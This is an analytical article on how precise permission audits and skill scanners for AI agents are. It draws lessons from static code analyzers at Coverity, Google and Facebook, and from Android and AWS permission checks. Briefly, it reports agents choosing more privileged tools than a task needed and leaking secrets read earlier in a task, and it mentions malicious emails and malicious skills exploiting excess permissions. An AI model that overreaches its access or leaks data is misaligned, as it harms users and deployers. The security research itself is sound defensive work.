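Suppose a company audits 10,000 combinations of permissions, of which 1% carry a real risk. The audit has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, so it flags 95 of the 100 risky combinations and 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 2,075 flags are correct, a precision of about 4.6%. Reviewers would have to read about 22 flags for every real risk they find.

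Better recall would hardly help. If the audit found all 100 risky combinations, its precision would rise only to 4.8%. To find the false positive rate that a given precision p requires, the formula can be solved for f:

f = rb(1 − p) / (p(1 − b))

Precision reaches 90% in this example only if f is at most 0.95% × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.11%. The audit could then raise at most about 10 false flags on the 9,900 harmless combinations, instead of 1,980.

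The table gives the precision for other values, with recall fixed at 95%.

| False positive rate | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 34.5% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 16.1% | 67.9% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The base rate depends on what the flag is supposed to mean. According to ClawHub's verdicts, 0.3% of skills are malicious. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 9.6% of 68,312 skills were over-privileged, meaning that they perform an action the user's task does not permit or does not require. They identified these by running the skills in a test environment with and without the suspect actions. An audit with the recall and false positive rate of the example would have a precision of 1.4% at a base rate of 0.3%, and 34% at a base rate of 9.6%. A vendor can therefore make the same scanner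 look much better by counting excess permissions as real risks rather than only malicious behaviour.

The share of cases flagged limits a scanner's precision, even when its false positive rate is unknown. If 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious and a scanner flagged 41.9% of all skills there, at most 2.4% of the flagged skills would be malicious, even if the scanner caught every malicious one. For a scanner that flagged 3.8% of a marketplace with the same base rate, that maximum would be 26%.

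### Why small benchmarks say little about the field

On the Agent Audit benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found 40 of 42 faults and raised six false alarms. The benchmark can't provide the false positive rate that the formula needs. Their precision of 87% is also uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 74% to 94%. For the configuration rules alone, the interval is 39% to 82%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the choice of samples probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues, who also wrote the analyzer, built the benchmark from published vulnerabilities, patterns found in real agent code and known attacks on configurations. Its 22 samples contain almost two faults each on average, so an analyzer has far more chances to flag a real fault than in an ordinary collection of agents. On the team's simpler, artificial test files, the analyzer had reached a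 precision of 98.5%.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report results on harmless cases. Its tool tests the instruction files that coding agents read in a repository by removing one requested permission at a time and checking whether the agent can still complete its task. The tool detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless files (3.5%), so 314 of its 317 flags in this test were correct (99% precision).

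If only 1% of files in the field were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 22%. This figure is uncertain because three errors in 85 are compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 9.9%, which corresponds to a precision from 46% down to 9%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false flags.

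A benchmark can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 100 over-privileged and 100 benign skills, and it flagged 95 of the over-privileged skills and six of the benign ones. At those rates, about 63% of its flags in their larger collection, which had a 9.6% base rate of over-privileged skills, should have been correct. But when the researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills from that collection by hand, they estimated that 94% of the flags were valid. That implies a false positive rate of roughly 0.6%, compared with 6% in the benchmark.

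The benign skills in the benchmark were probably harder to classify than average. Wu and colleagues chose them to cover different types of skill and operation, whereas many skills in a marketplace do little that could be mistaken for a risk. The team also did the hand check themselves, so it may be generous. Still, a false positive rate measured on one set of harmless cases may be wrong by a factor of ten for another, and the precision calculated from it will then be wrong too.

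The same test included six other tools. One of them, Skill Scanner, flagged 81 of the over-privileged skills and 26 of the benign ones, for a precision of 76%. At a base rate of 9.6%, the same error rates would give a precision of 25%. The ranking of the tools may stay the same in the field, but the percentages will probably change.

### What is known about agents in use

None of these studies measures the precision of audits of the permissions held by agents that companies have deployed. Audits of public registries, such as the one by the security research group Unit 42, don't measure it either, because they cover what is available rather than what a company has connected.

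The nearest data come from one part of CatchBench, in which Zhao and colleagues compared the tools that the coding agent SWE-agent had with those it used in a recorded run, for 130 configurations. The published scores imply that about 40% of the tools went unused. No method beat flagging every tool on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the rule for risky permissions scored close to zero. However, going unused in one run is weak evidence that a tool is unnecessary, because an agent may need some tools, such as one for undoing changes, only when something has gone wrong.

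Figures for ordinary software suggest that unused permissions are very common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts and services on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. If companies grant permissions to agents in the same way, an audit that flags unused permissions will usually be correct, but it will flag almost everything. Other audits look for paths an attacker could exploit, which may be much rarer in the same agents.

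Usage records could also make excessive permissions look necessary. The same paper cites a test of 11 language models acting as agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed. An audit that treated every logged permission as necessary would have passed those choices.

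## What companies learned from static analyzers of code

Little published work covers how people respond to flags from a permission audit. The companies that build and use static analyzers of code have published much more about how programmers respond to warnings. Coverity, Google and Facebook all found that programmers ignored or dismissed many correct warnings. Programmers cared about precision, but also about when a warning arrived, whether they understood it and how much work the fix took.

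Most of these publications use "false positive rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false (100% minus the precision), not the share of harmless cases that get flagged.

### Coverity's choice to miss some faults

Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* how they turned a research analyzer into a commercial product. Coverity began selling the analyzer in 2002. By December 2009 the company had about 700 customers, whose code totaled more than a billion lines.

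Coverity's analyzer was deliberately unsound. It searched for as many faults as it could find and did not try to prove that none remained. Its engineers could therefore make it skip any kind of code that produced many false warnings, including whole functions or files in extreme cases. This approach was controversial among researchers around 2000 but almost standard in commercial analyzers by 2010.

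Missed faults usually did Coverity no harm, because customers did not know about them. But some prospective customers planted faults in their own code to test the analyzer, and others checked whether it would have found a fault that had recently hurt them. Existing customers also objected when an upgrade stopped reporting faults they had already inspected, even if it reported many new ones.

False warnings were much more visible. To win a customer, Coverity sent a salesperson and an engineer to run the analyzer on the company's code and present the results within hours, so they had no time to remove false warnings first. If the first few warnings were false (Bessey and colleagues suggest three), people tended to dismiss the whole tool. A false-warning rate above 30% easily caused problems, and Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its stable checkers, the parts of the analyzer that each look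 for one type of fault. When the engineers had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false warnings to finding more faults.

These levels come from the company's experience with customers. Bessey and colleagues give no data on how use of the analyzer changed as the share of false warnings rose. They also don't explain whether the 30% includes the many correct warnings that customers misunderstood.

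One program, for example, set aside memory for two numbers and then cleared enough memory for three, which overwrote the variable next to them. The programmer called the warning false because the overwriting was intentional. Another programmer argued heatedly that the language standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, then proposed agreeing to disagree. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which users who distrust the tool label complicated warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. A correct warning can start the cycle if nobody understands it. The team had once expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but this experience changed their minds.

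Coverity dropped some checkers because users could not follow their warnings. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Its engineers could find these errors fairly easily but could not explain them to many users. They reasoned that to believe a result from a complicated analysis, a user would have to repeat that analysis mentally. They instead used their most sophisticated methods to remove false warnings, since users do not have to follow the reasoning behind warnings they never see.

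The effort and risk of repairs also affected what customers did. Companies with fewer than 1,000 warnings generally fixed them all. Companies with more often recorded the existing warnings as a baseline and fixed only new ones, which is sensible when a change to old, working code might break it. This made improvements to the analyzer unwelcome. One company had fixed about 1,200 of its 2,400 reported faults when it installed a new version, which reported 3,600. Its manager was furious, both because the work seemed undone and because the old version had missed so much. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, which ruled out some better methods of analysis.

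### Google's three attempts to introduce FindBugs

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to get the company's engineers to use FindBugs, a static analyzer for Java. In the first, which began in 2006, FindBugs ran every night over all of Google's Java code and listed its findings on a central dashboard. It found hundreds of faults, but few engineers visited the dashboard because doing so was not part of their normal work and they had trouble telling new warnings from old ones.

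For the second attempt, a small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, Google held a "Fixit" week in which hundreds of engineers worked on FindBugs warnings.

| Fixit week, May 2009 | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

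The low share of fixes does not mean that most of the warnings were false. Pugh (2012), one of the two creators of FindBugs, reported in a slide presentation that engineers submitted about 8,000 reviews during the Fixit, often several for the same warning. In more than 81% of these reviews, the engineers judged that the fault must or should be fixed. Google concluded that many of the warnings identified actual bugs, but that a significant fraction were not important enough to fix.

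Pugh's slides also report that more than 1,500 issues disappeared from the code within several days, over twice the number in Google's later account. The slides list "more than 600 fixed" directly under the number of bug reports, so the 640 figure may omit faults that engineers fixed without filing a report. If so, the share fixed was closer to 38% than to 16%. Even at 38%, engineers fixed fewer than half of the warnings they reviewed, during a week Google had set aside for this work.

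In its third attempt, Google moved the warnings into code review, where another programmer reads each change before it enters the shared code. FindBugs ran whenever somebody sent a change for review, and posted its warnings as comments. Developers could suppress false warnings and hide low-confidence ones. Google stopped this in 2011, when it replaced its review software. By then, developers had lost confidence in the tool because of effective false positives (warnings on which the recipient takes no positive action). The personal filters also meant that two people working on the same code could see different warnings.

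Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues add in *Tricorder* (2015) that the system could not keep up with the amount of code, so its comments were often late or out of date. In 2014 only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so just once. Google had also tried analyzers from Coverity and its competitor Klocwork, but both had largely fallen out of use.

This third attempt failed even though FindBugs reached developers during code review, the same stage at which Google later succeeded. Good timing was therefore not enough by itself.

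### What Google's developers accepted

Google had more success with compiler errors. A compiler turns source code into a program that can run, and an error stops it from finishing. Google's C++ compiler team had found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it made new checks produce errors instead. Before switching on a check, the team searched all of Google's code for existing cases of the problem and fixed them automatically. Google then built Error Prone, which adds similar checks to the Java compiler. One of them detects tests that can never fail because the programmer swapped their two inputs.

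Because an error stops everyone's work, Google set strict requirements for these checks. The error must be easy to understand and fix, and the check must concern correctness, not style, and produce no effective false positives. Many serious faults do not qualify because no program can detect them reliably or repair them mechanically.

Google surveyed developers who had seen one of these errors while writing code and developers who had been sent a ready-made fix for the same problem in finished code. They considered 74% of the issues in new code to be real problems, compared with 21% in finished code. The 2018 article attributes this difference to a "survivor effect". By the time code is finished, testing and review have usually caught the harmful faults, and those that remain tend to be milder. Warnings about old code therefore point to less that is worth fixing, and they also arrive at an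 inconvenient time.

The survey also suggests that an easy repair matters. Of the developers who received a ready-made repair for finished code, 57% were happy, 41% were neutral and 2% complained. Few of the underlying issues seemed like real problems to them, but they only had to read and approve a small change that a program had already written and tested.

For checks that do not meet the compiler standard, Google built Tricorder, a platform that runs many analyzers and posts their warnings in code review. By default, most analyzers comment only on lines that the developer has just changed. Up to 10% of a check's warnings may be effective false positives. The warnings must be easy to understand, include guidance on how to fix the problem, and concern something that could significantly affect code quality. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that its first author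 chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although the limit later seemed to suit developers and to match those at other companies.

Each warning comes with a "Not useful" button, which files a bug report with the analyzer's maintainers. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the change's author to deal with a warning. If an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the Tricorder team switches it off until its maintainers improve it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, a ratio of about 5%. Google later put the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%.

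If that rate of effective false positives comes from the clicks, it is probably too low. Tricorder was producing about 93,000 results a day in 2015, so for most results, probably nobody clicked either button. Some developers will have fixed the code without clicking, but others will have ignored the warning, and the clicks don't record those effective false positives. The clicks are more useful for identifying the analyzers that annoy developers most than for estimating the rate.

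The bug reports also showed that the wording of a warning was often at fault. In 2014 the Error Prone team added a check for calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only one type of placeholder, "%s", and developers were using others. About once a week somebody reported the check as wrong, though it was correct every time. The team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only "%s", and the reports stopped. Sadowski and colleagues describe another analyzer for which misread messages caused 75% of the bug reports from Tricorder. Rewording a message doesn't change the analyzer's precision, so these cases isolate the effect of clarity better than anything else in Google's record. However, they measure complaints, and developers may stop complaining without fixing the fault.

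Google's Tricorder at first let each developer hide the results of particular analyzers. When Google removed these settings, developers complained immediately, and their complaints exposed faults in the analyzers. A C++ checker had been running on Objective-C files as well, where its results were useless, and the Objective-C developers had hidden them. Google fixed that checker and switched off one for web pages that was hardly ever helpful. Projects can still choose optional analyzers, but everyone working on a project sees the same warnings.

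Google's standards apply mainly to simple checks. Almost all of its analyzers examine one function at a time, and in 2018 the company said it had not deployed more complex ones partly because of the work needed to reduce their false positives. Google also said that reviewers might tolerate a much higher share of false positives from security analyzers that identify critical problems.

### The same analyzer at two points in Facebook's workflow

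Facebook deployed analyzers that trace a fault through many functions. One of them, Infer, checks mobile apps and server code for faults such as crashes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Infer at first ran once a night on all of the company's Android code. Its team read the list of issues and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but the developers acted on almost none of them.

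The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of what it reported. The analysis and its share of false warnings had not changed.

Chance cannot explain the difference, even though the first group of warnings was small. If developers had a 70% chance of fixing each one, the probability of their fixing two or fewer out of 20 would be well under one in a million. But the two groups differed in more than timing. The nightly list covered faults that had been in the code for some time, while in code review Infer reported only faults that the new change introduced. The survivor effect at Google suggests that the older faults were also less harmful. The team had to guess who should receive the nightly warnings, whereas the later ones went to whoever had just written the faulty code.

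Facebook's developers cited two of these differences to explain their behaviour. They said a warning about old code forced them to put aside their current problem and recall another, and that it often had nothing to do with their past or present work. The episode is strong evidence that a precise analyzer can still fail, but we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from timing alone.

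The developers fixed a smaller share of Infer's warnings about concurrency errors, about 50% in the period up to March 2018. They still valued these warnings because such errors are hard to find by other means. Coverity had stopped reporting errors of this type because users did not understand the explanations. At Facebook, engineers had asked for Infer's analysis because they were rebuilding the Android app so that several parts could run at the same time, which could have introduced many such errors. They made more than 2,500 fixes using it in the year to March 2018.

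The designers of this concurrency analysis proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the analyzer reports only real errors. This is the reverse of a soundness guarantee, and they had given up on proving that a program contains no such errors. The analyzer still seems to have missed few. During the previous year, nobody at Facebook had observed it miss an error of this kind in the Android app, apart from three misses caused by mistakes in the analyzer's own code.

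Facebook's security analyzer for the code behind its website, Zoncolan, follows untrusted input through the program to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation. It could process more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. Facebook delivered Zoncolan's warnings in three ways, depending on how reliable they were.

| Where the warning appears | Who receives it | Which warnings |
|---|---|---|
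| List for the whole codebase | Security engineers | All of them |
| Queue for new changes | Security engineer on duty | Categories that testing has shown to be fairly reliable |
| Comment in code review | Author and reviewers of the change | The most reliable categories |

Warnings in a new category first go on the list for the whole codebase. When security engineers find a false warning there, they explain the mistake to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the analyzer. By 2019 about a third of the categories had advanced far enough to run on new changes.

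Over six months, Facebook used Zoncolan to prevent 211 severe security faults in new changes and find 122 in existing code. The list of warnings about existing code thus accounted for more than a third of the severe faults, although a similar list had failed completely with Infer. Zoncolan's list probably worked because security engineers read such lists as part of their job and were looking for faults serious enough to justify the interruption. Facebook also accepted more false warnings from its security analysis than from other checks because a missed fault could do more damage.

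Zoncolan's users acted on about 80% of its warnings, but this isn't comparable with Infer's 70% because acting on a warning can mean different things. In code review, it means changing the code so that the warning disappears. For the list of old warnings, it can mean that a security engineer assigned a task to another team. An assigned task may not lead to a repair. During Google's Fixit, 44% of the reviewed warnings led to a bug report, but engineers fixed only 16% by the company's count.

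Developers also act on warnings that are wrong. Researchers often train models to predict which warnings deserve attention, using records of which ones developers acted on. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) criticises this practice because some of those warnings were not real bugs, and it proposes ranking warnings by how likely they are to be real bugs. When developers act on a high share of warnings, that share can therefore overstate an analyzer's precision, whereas the Fixit's low repair rate understated it.

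### What developers reported in interviews and surveys

The company accounts mostly come from people who built the tools. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), asked the users. They interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company and the other four graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought that using the tools was beneficial, but most also had complaints:

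| Subject of the complaint | Developers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Adapting the tool to their needs | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 |
| Support for working in a team | 9 |

These numbers count the people who raised each subject and don't measure how much it affected their behaviour. The categories also overlap. Some interviewees thought that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tool presented its results better, which suggests that precision and clarity can partly make up for each other. Most interviewees wanted the tool to propose repairs, but several had reservations. One preferred to make changes by hand because earlier automatic ones had gone wrong, and another worried that a repair might change how the program behaved.

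For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016), Christakis and Bird invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. They ranked unwanted checks that were on by default as the biggest difficulty in using analyzers, followed by bad warning messages and then too many false positives. Missed faults ranked 14th out of 15.

Christakis and Bird also asked developers for the largest share of false warnings they would tolerate. Of the respondents, 90% would accept 5% false warnings, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird recommend a limit of 15–20%, although more than half of the respondents would reject an analyzer at 15%. Google's limit of 10% fits the answers better, if developers behave as they predicted.

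Developers' survey answers about how many false alarms they would tolerate may not predict whether they act on warnings. Infer's developers estimated that fewer than 20% of its warnings were false. With that same share, programmers fixed almost none of the reported problems in one setting and more than 70% in another, and a survey question about tolerance leaves out the setting. Developers' stated wishes also matched Microsoft's actual problems poorly. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents in the company's online services and classified 65% as reliability errors, which developers had ranked ninth among the faults they wanted analyzers to find.

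The surveyed developers split almost evenly when asked to choose between false alarms and missed faults. Fewer false warnings were preferred by 49.3%, even if that meant missing some real faults, while 50.7% preferred to find more faults and put up with the false warnings. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a review of the field, cites the survey as evidence that developers will accept some missed faults in return for far fewer false positives, but only about half of those surveyed chose that option. The even split is also hard to reconcile with how low developers ranked missed faults among their complaints. Perhaps people care about missed faults when asked but, like Coverity's customers, seldom notice them in daily use.

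Companies that kept their analyzers are over-represented in all this evidence. Bessey and colleagues write mainly about customers who bought the product, and mention the companies that turned it down only in anecdotes. The Google and Facebook articles describe tools that were in daily use when the articles appeared. Google's three failures are a partial exception, but the company published its account of them together with what came next. A company that tried one analyzer and gave up would have had little reason to write about it. Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used such tools.

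Microsoft's survey comes closest to filling the gap, because 30% of its respondents did not use analyzers. In answer to another question, 9% of respondents, about 34 people, said they had used one and stopped. The most common reason, given by 24% of that group, was that their team no longer required it. Another 21% could not find an analyzer that suited them, often because of their programming language, and 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. These percentages are rough because the group is so small, but they suggest that many developers stop using analyzers for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

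Coverity's target of 20% and Google's limit of 10% are uncertain guides for anyone choosing a limit on false warnings. Tools survived at those levels, but nobody knows how many others had equally few false warnings and failed. At least two tools came close to Coverity's target without persuading developers to make many repairs: FindBugs during the Fixit, when reviewers judged more than 81% of the faults worth fixing, and Infer when it delivered its warnings in a nightly list.

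### Recent work on messages and repairs

Academic research has paid less attention to users than the companies' experience suggests it should. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed papers published through 2024 on 246 static analyzers for security. The most common evaluation, used in 182 papers, showed that the analyzer could find faults but gave no statistics beyond a count. Only 43 papers measured precision, and five measured usability.

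Only 11.8% of the papers reported a fault that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% reported faults that the developers of the affected software had confirmed or that had received an official vulnerability number. A paper that doesn't discuss exploitation may still have found exploitable faults, so these percentages don't measure precision. But they mean that most of this literature gives a company little idea of how many warnings would be worth its time.

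Umann and Porkoláb, in *Confirming the Impact of Warning Message Quality in the Clang Static Analyzer* (2026), tested the effect of clarity directly. The Clang Static Analyzer explains a fault as a series of steps through the code. They took five small programs based on real faults and prepared two or three explanations for each, 13 in total. They collected 64 responses, mostly through Ericsson and meetings of C++ programmers in Hungary. Each person saw one randomly chosen explanation per program and rated the usefulness of every step from 1 to 4.

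An explanation became worse if it highlighted a function unrelated to the fault or left out a related one. Cutting the opening steps, which describe how the program reached the faulty function, sometimes did no harm. For low-level functions, readers sometimes preferred a one-line summary to a step-by-step account.

People rated different explanations of the same fault, so precision could not have caused the differences. However, the scoring method favours longer explanations because it adds up how far each step's rating is above or below the midpoint of 2.5. An explanation with ten steps rated 3 scores 5 points, while one with four such steps scores 2. The study also measured opinions of the explanations, not whether anyone repaired the fault.

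*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* describes a study that found a strong correlation between how often developers fix a warning and whether it gives them enough context to understand and repair the fault. This may be partly because simple faults are easier both to explain and to fix.

AI agents could now take over much of the repair work. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is correct, then either writes a repair or suppresses the warning. Before a repair is accepted, a separate step builds the program, checks that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the project's tests. The agent produced plausible fixes for 96.8% of the 1,000 warnings in the evaluation, taking an average of four minutes per warning.

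"Plausible" here means that the result passed those automatic checks. A change can remove a warning and pass every test but still alter behaviour that no test covers. One developer interviewed by Johnson and colleagues worried about this. Someone still has to review the changes, as at Google, where developers approved each automatic repair to their own code. At four minutes each, the agent could work through all 9,473 warnings from Google's Fixit in about 26 days running continuously, or in about one day with 26 copies. Reviewers would then have to read thousands of proposed changes, many of them for faults that engineers in 2009 had not considered worth fixing.

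## How far that experience applies to permissions

Coverity, Google and Facebook learned how programmers respond to warnings about faults in code. A permission flag differs from a code warning in what makes it correct, how much effort the repair takes and how an attacker could exploit the problem. Audits of Android apps and cloud access policies are closer precedents because they also check permissions, and some run at very large scale.

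### Faults in code and excess in permissions

A program that writes past the end of its memory is faulty whatever its author intended, even if the author disputes the fault, as some of Coverity's customers did. But a permission is excessive only relative to its purpose. An agent that searches for duplicate accounts needs to read every customer record, while an agent that answers questions about single orders doesn't, yet the permission looks the same in both configurations.

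A source-code audit shows how much harder it is to find problems that depend on intent. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the runtime of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer. The runtime is the ordinary software that surrounds the model, builds prompts, executes tool calls and checks permissions. They wrote 47 rules for the code analyzer Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, which can also take account of calls between functions. On 217 published security faults that they had not used to write the rules, adding the rules raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

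The table gives the recall with the new rules for four types of fault, out of all 446 in the benchmark.

| Type of fault | Faults | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link to a file elsewhere | 15 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Escaping a permitted folder | 31 | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| Bypassing authorisation | 77 | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Incomplete blocklist | 16 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The rules worked best on faults with a recurring code pattern, such as opening a file without checking whether its name is a link. They worked worst on blocklists with a missing entry, because the code looks correct unless somebody specifies what the list should contain. CodeQL did better than Semgrep on authorisation because it could detect whether a function called a named helper that checks permissions. But it had no pattern to match when the missing rule concerned, for example, which session owns which resource.

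These recall figures are probably too high, because a fault counted as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the developers had changed to fix it. A warning about an unrelated file path could therefore count as finding an authorisation fault.

On OpenClaw's current code, the rules produced 3,473 findings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 findings from each tool, and three in each set were correct, a precision of 12%. They spread the sample across the rules, and none of the sampled findings from the rules that fired most often were correct, so the precision over all findings may be even lower. Many rules relied on a variable's name to indicate whether an attacker could control it, but the variable often held a trusted setting.

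A permission audit has the same difficulty as the blocklist rules, since the configuration doesn't show what the company wants the agent to do. But some code warnings also depend on intent. Semgrep flags a web server that accepts connections from any address, which is risky on a private machine but necessary for a public site.

### What a repair takes away

After a programmer fixes a memory fault, the program usually still does everything it did before. But removing a permission takes away something the agent could do, and the agent may stop working if a task needs that permission.

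*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measures this drawback. Their system sits between an agent and its tools, narrows the agent's requests, and removes protected records and fields from the tools' replies. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent's input or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

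With the system in place, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the agents also fulfilled fewer of the tasks, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. The share of tasks completed usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points, because many of the tasks completed without the system had exposed protected data. The team built the tasks around protected data, so the 57.6% rate is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

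Even careful narrowing therefore made the agents somewhat less useful, and deleting whole tools would probably make them even less so. A team can have a good reason not to fix a permission that the audit correctly flagged, so the repair rate is a poor measure of the audit's precision. Ready-made repairs also help less than they did at Google, because deleting a permission is easy but the company may not learn that the agent needed it until an unusual task comes up.

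### Paths that never occur in normal use

The survivor effect that Google described, in which testing and review remove the more harmful faults from finished code, applies only to faults that appear in normal use. The support agent could run for a year with the permissions needed for a leak and never leak anything, but that record would be weak evidence of how it would handle a malicious email from a stranger. *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem on phones, where malware can use permissions that an app holds but does not need, for instance by injecting code into the app.

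Security faults in code can also stay hidden until an attacker looks for them. Facebook's list of old security warnings was productive, unlike its list of old warnings about crashes and similar faults. In this respect, permission flags are more like security warnings than like code warnings in general. "This never happens" may be a good reason to dismiss a warning about a rare crash, but it justifies dismissing a permission flag only if something outside the model blocks the path.

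An agent can also take a harmful path without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent may read a secret in one step of a task and include it in an ordinary message in a later step.

### Android permissions that apps never use

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, built Stowaway, a static analyzer that flags permissions an app requests but doesn't need. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 functions, so the team modified Android to log every permission check, ran automated tests and found checks in 1,259 functions. Stowaway identifies the Android functions an app's code calls, works out the largest set of permissions these could need, and flags every requested permission outside that set.

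About a third of the 940 apps in the study had at least one unnecessary permission. The team checked 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had raised 42 flags in them, and 39 were correct, a precision of 93%. All three errors came from gaps in the team's list of what needs a permission. Two of the apps, for example, ran a system command that required the permission.

Stowaway was much more precise than the agent audits because it overestimates what an app needs, so it doesn't flag unclear cases. For example, if an app uses a data store, Stowaway counts every permission associated with that store as one the app may need. A structural audit of an agent flags unclear cases because it overestimates what the agent can do. Stowaway's approach misses some unnecessary permissions, and the team did not measure how many.

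The method does not transfer directly to agents. Because an agent's model can call any tool it has been given, the largest set of permissions the agent could need is all of them. Stowaway also does not assess intent. A torch app that copied its user's contacts would pass, because it uses its permission to read contacts.

Felt and colleagues looked for the causes of the extra permissions but did not study how developers responded to the flags. More than half of the over-privileged apps had just one extra permission, and many of the extras came from developers' confusion. Of the apps that unnecessarily requested access to the camera, 81% used the phone's own camera app to take the picture, which requires no permission. Developers also had a reason to request more permissions than they needed, since an app would not update automatically if its new version requested more. A company that requires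 a new approval for every added permission gives the builders of its agents a similar reason.

### How developers answered Google Play's warnings

In August 2017, Google began warning developers about unusual permissions in apps on its app store, Google Play. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system compares each app with 150 to 200 others that do similar things, which it finds mainly from their descriptions. At first it flagged a permission if fewer than 1% of those apps requested it. The system thus uses what similar apps do as a proxy for what the developer intends. This proxy is imperfect because an app may have a feature that all its peers lack, so Google (2020) leaves the final decision to developers.

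The table compares the warned apps with two groups that received no warning.

| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, warned | 19,215 | 59% |
| Unusual permissions, not warned | about 12,000 | 45% |
| No unusual permissions | more than 1 million | 9% |

The warnings seem to have had some effect, but much less than one would infer from the 59%. The difference from similar apps without a warning is 14 percentage points, and Google did not assign apps to these groups at random. The unwarned developers were those who did not receive the test reports containing the warnings.

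Developers also removed only 5,725 of the 28,446 flagged permissions, or 20%, by February 2019. Even if each of those came from a different app, about half of the 11,289 apps that removed permissions lost only ones that had not been flagged. The warning may have prompted their developers to review all their permissions, or the developers may have removed them for unrelated reasons.

Nobody checked which of the flagged permissions the apps needed, so the 20% does not measure precision. The rate varied from 65% for the phone's list of accounts to 7% for the camera, perhaps because an app that uses the camera loses a visible feature without it.

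This check would fail Google's 10% limit for code review if only removing the flagged permission counted as acting on a warning. Yet Google kept the check and in September 2018 raised the threshold to 3%, which produces more warnings. Developers may have tolerated it partly because there were so few warnings, about 1.5 per warned app over the whole period. Peddinti and colleagues had chosen the strict first threshold partly because they feared too many warnings would teach developers to ignore them.

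### Amazon's audits of cloud access policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers control access to their data with policies made up of statements that allow or deny requests. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a logical formula and checks it against every possible request. The customer or Amazon sets a limit, such as "only requests from the company's network may read these files", and Zelkova determines whether the policy allows anything beyond it.

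A simple search for risky patterns would often get this wrong. In one example, two policies let anybody send messages to a queue if the messages come from a particular source. They differ only in the operator that compares the sources. Zelkova flags only the second policy, because its operator also accepts requests that name no source, which lets anyone send messages.

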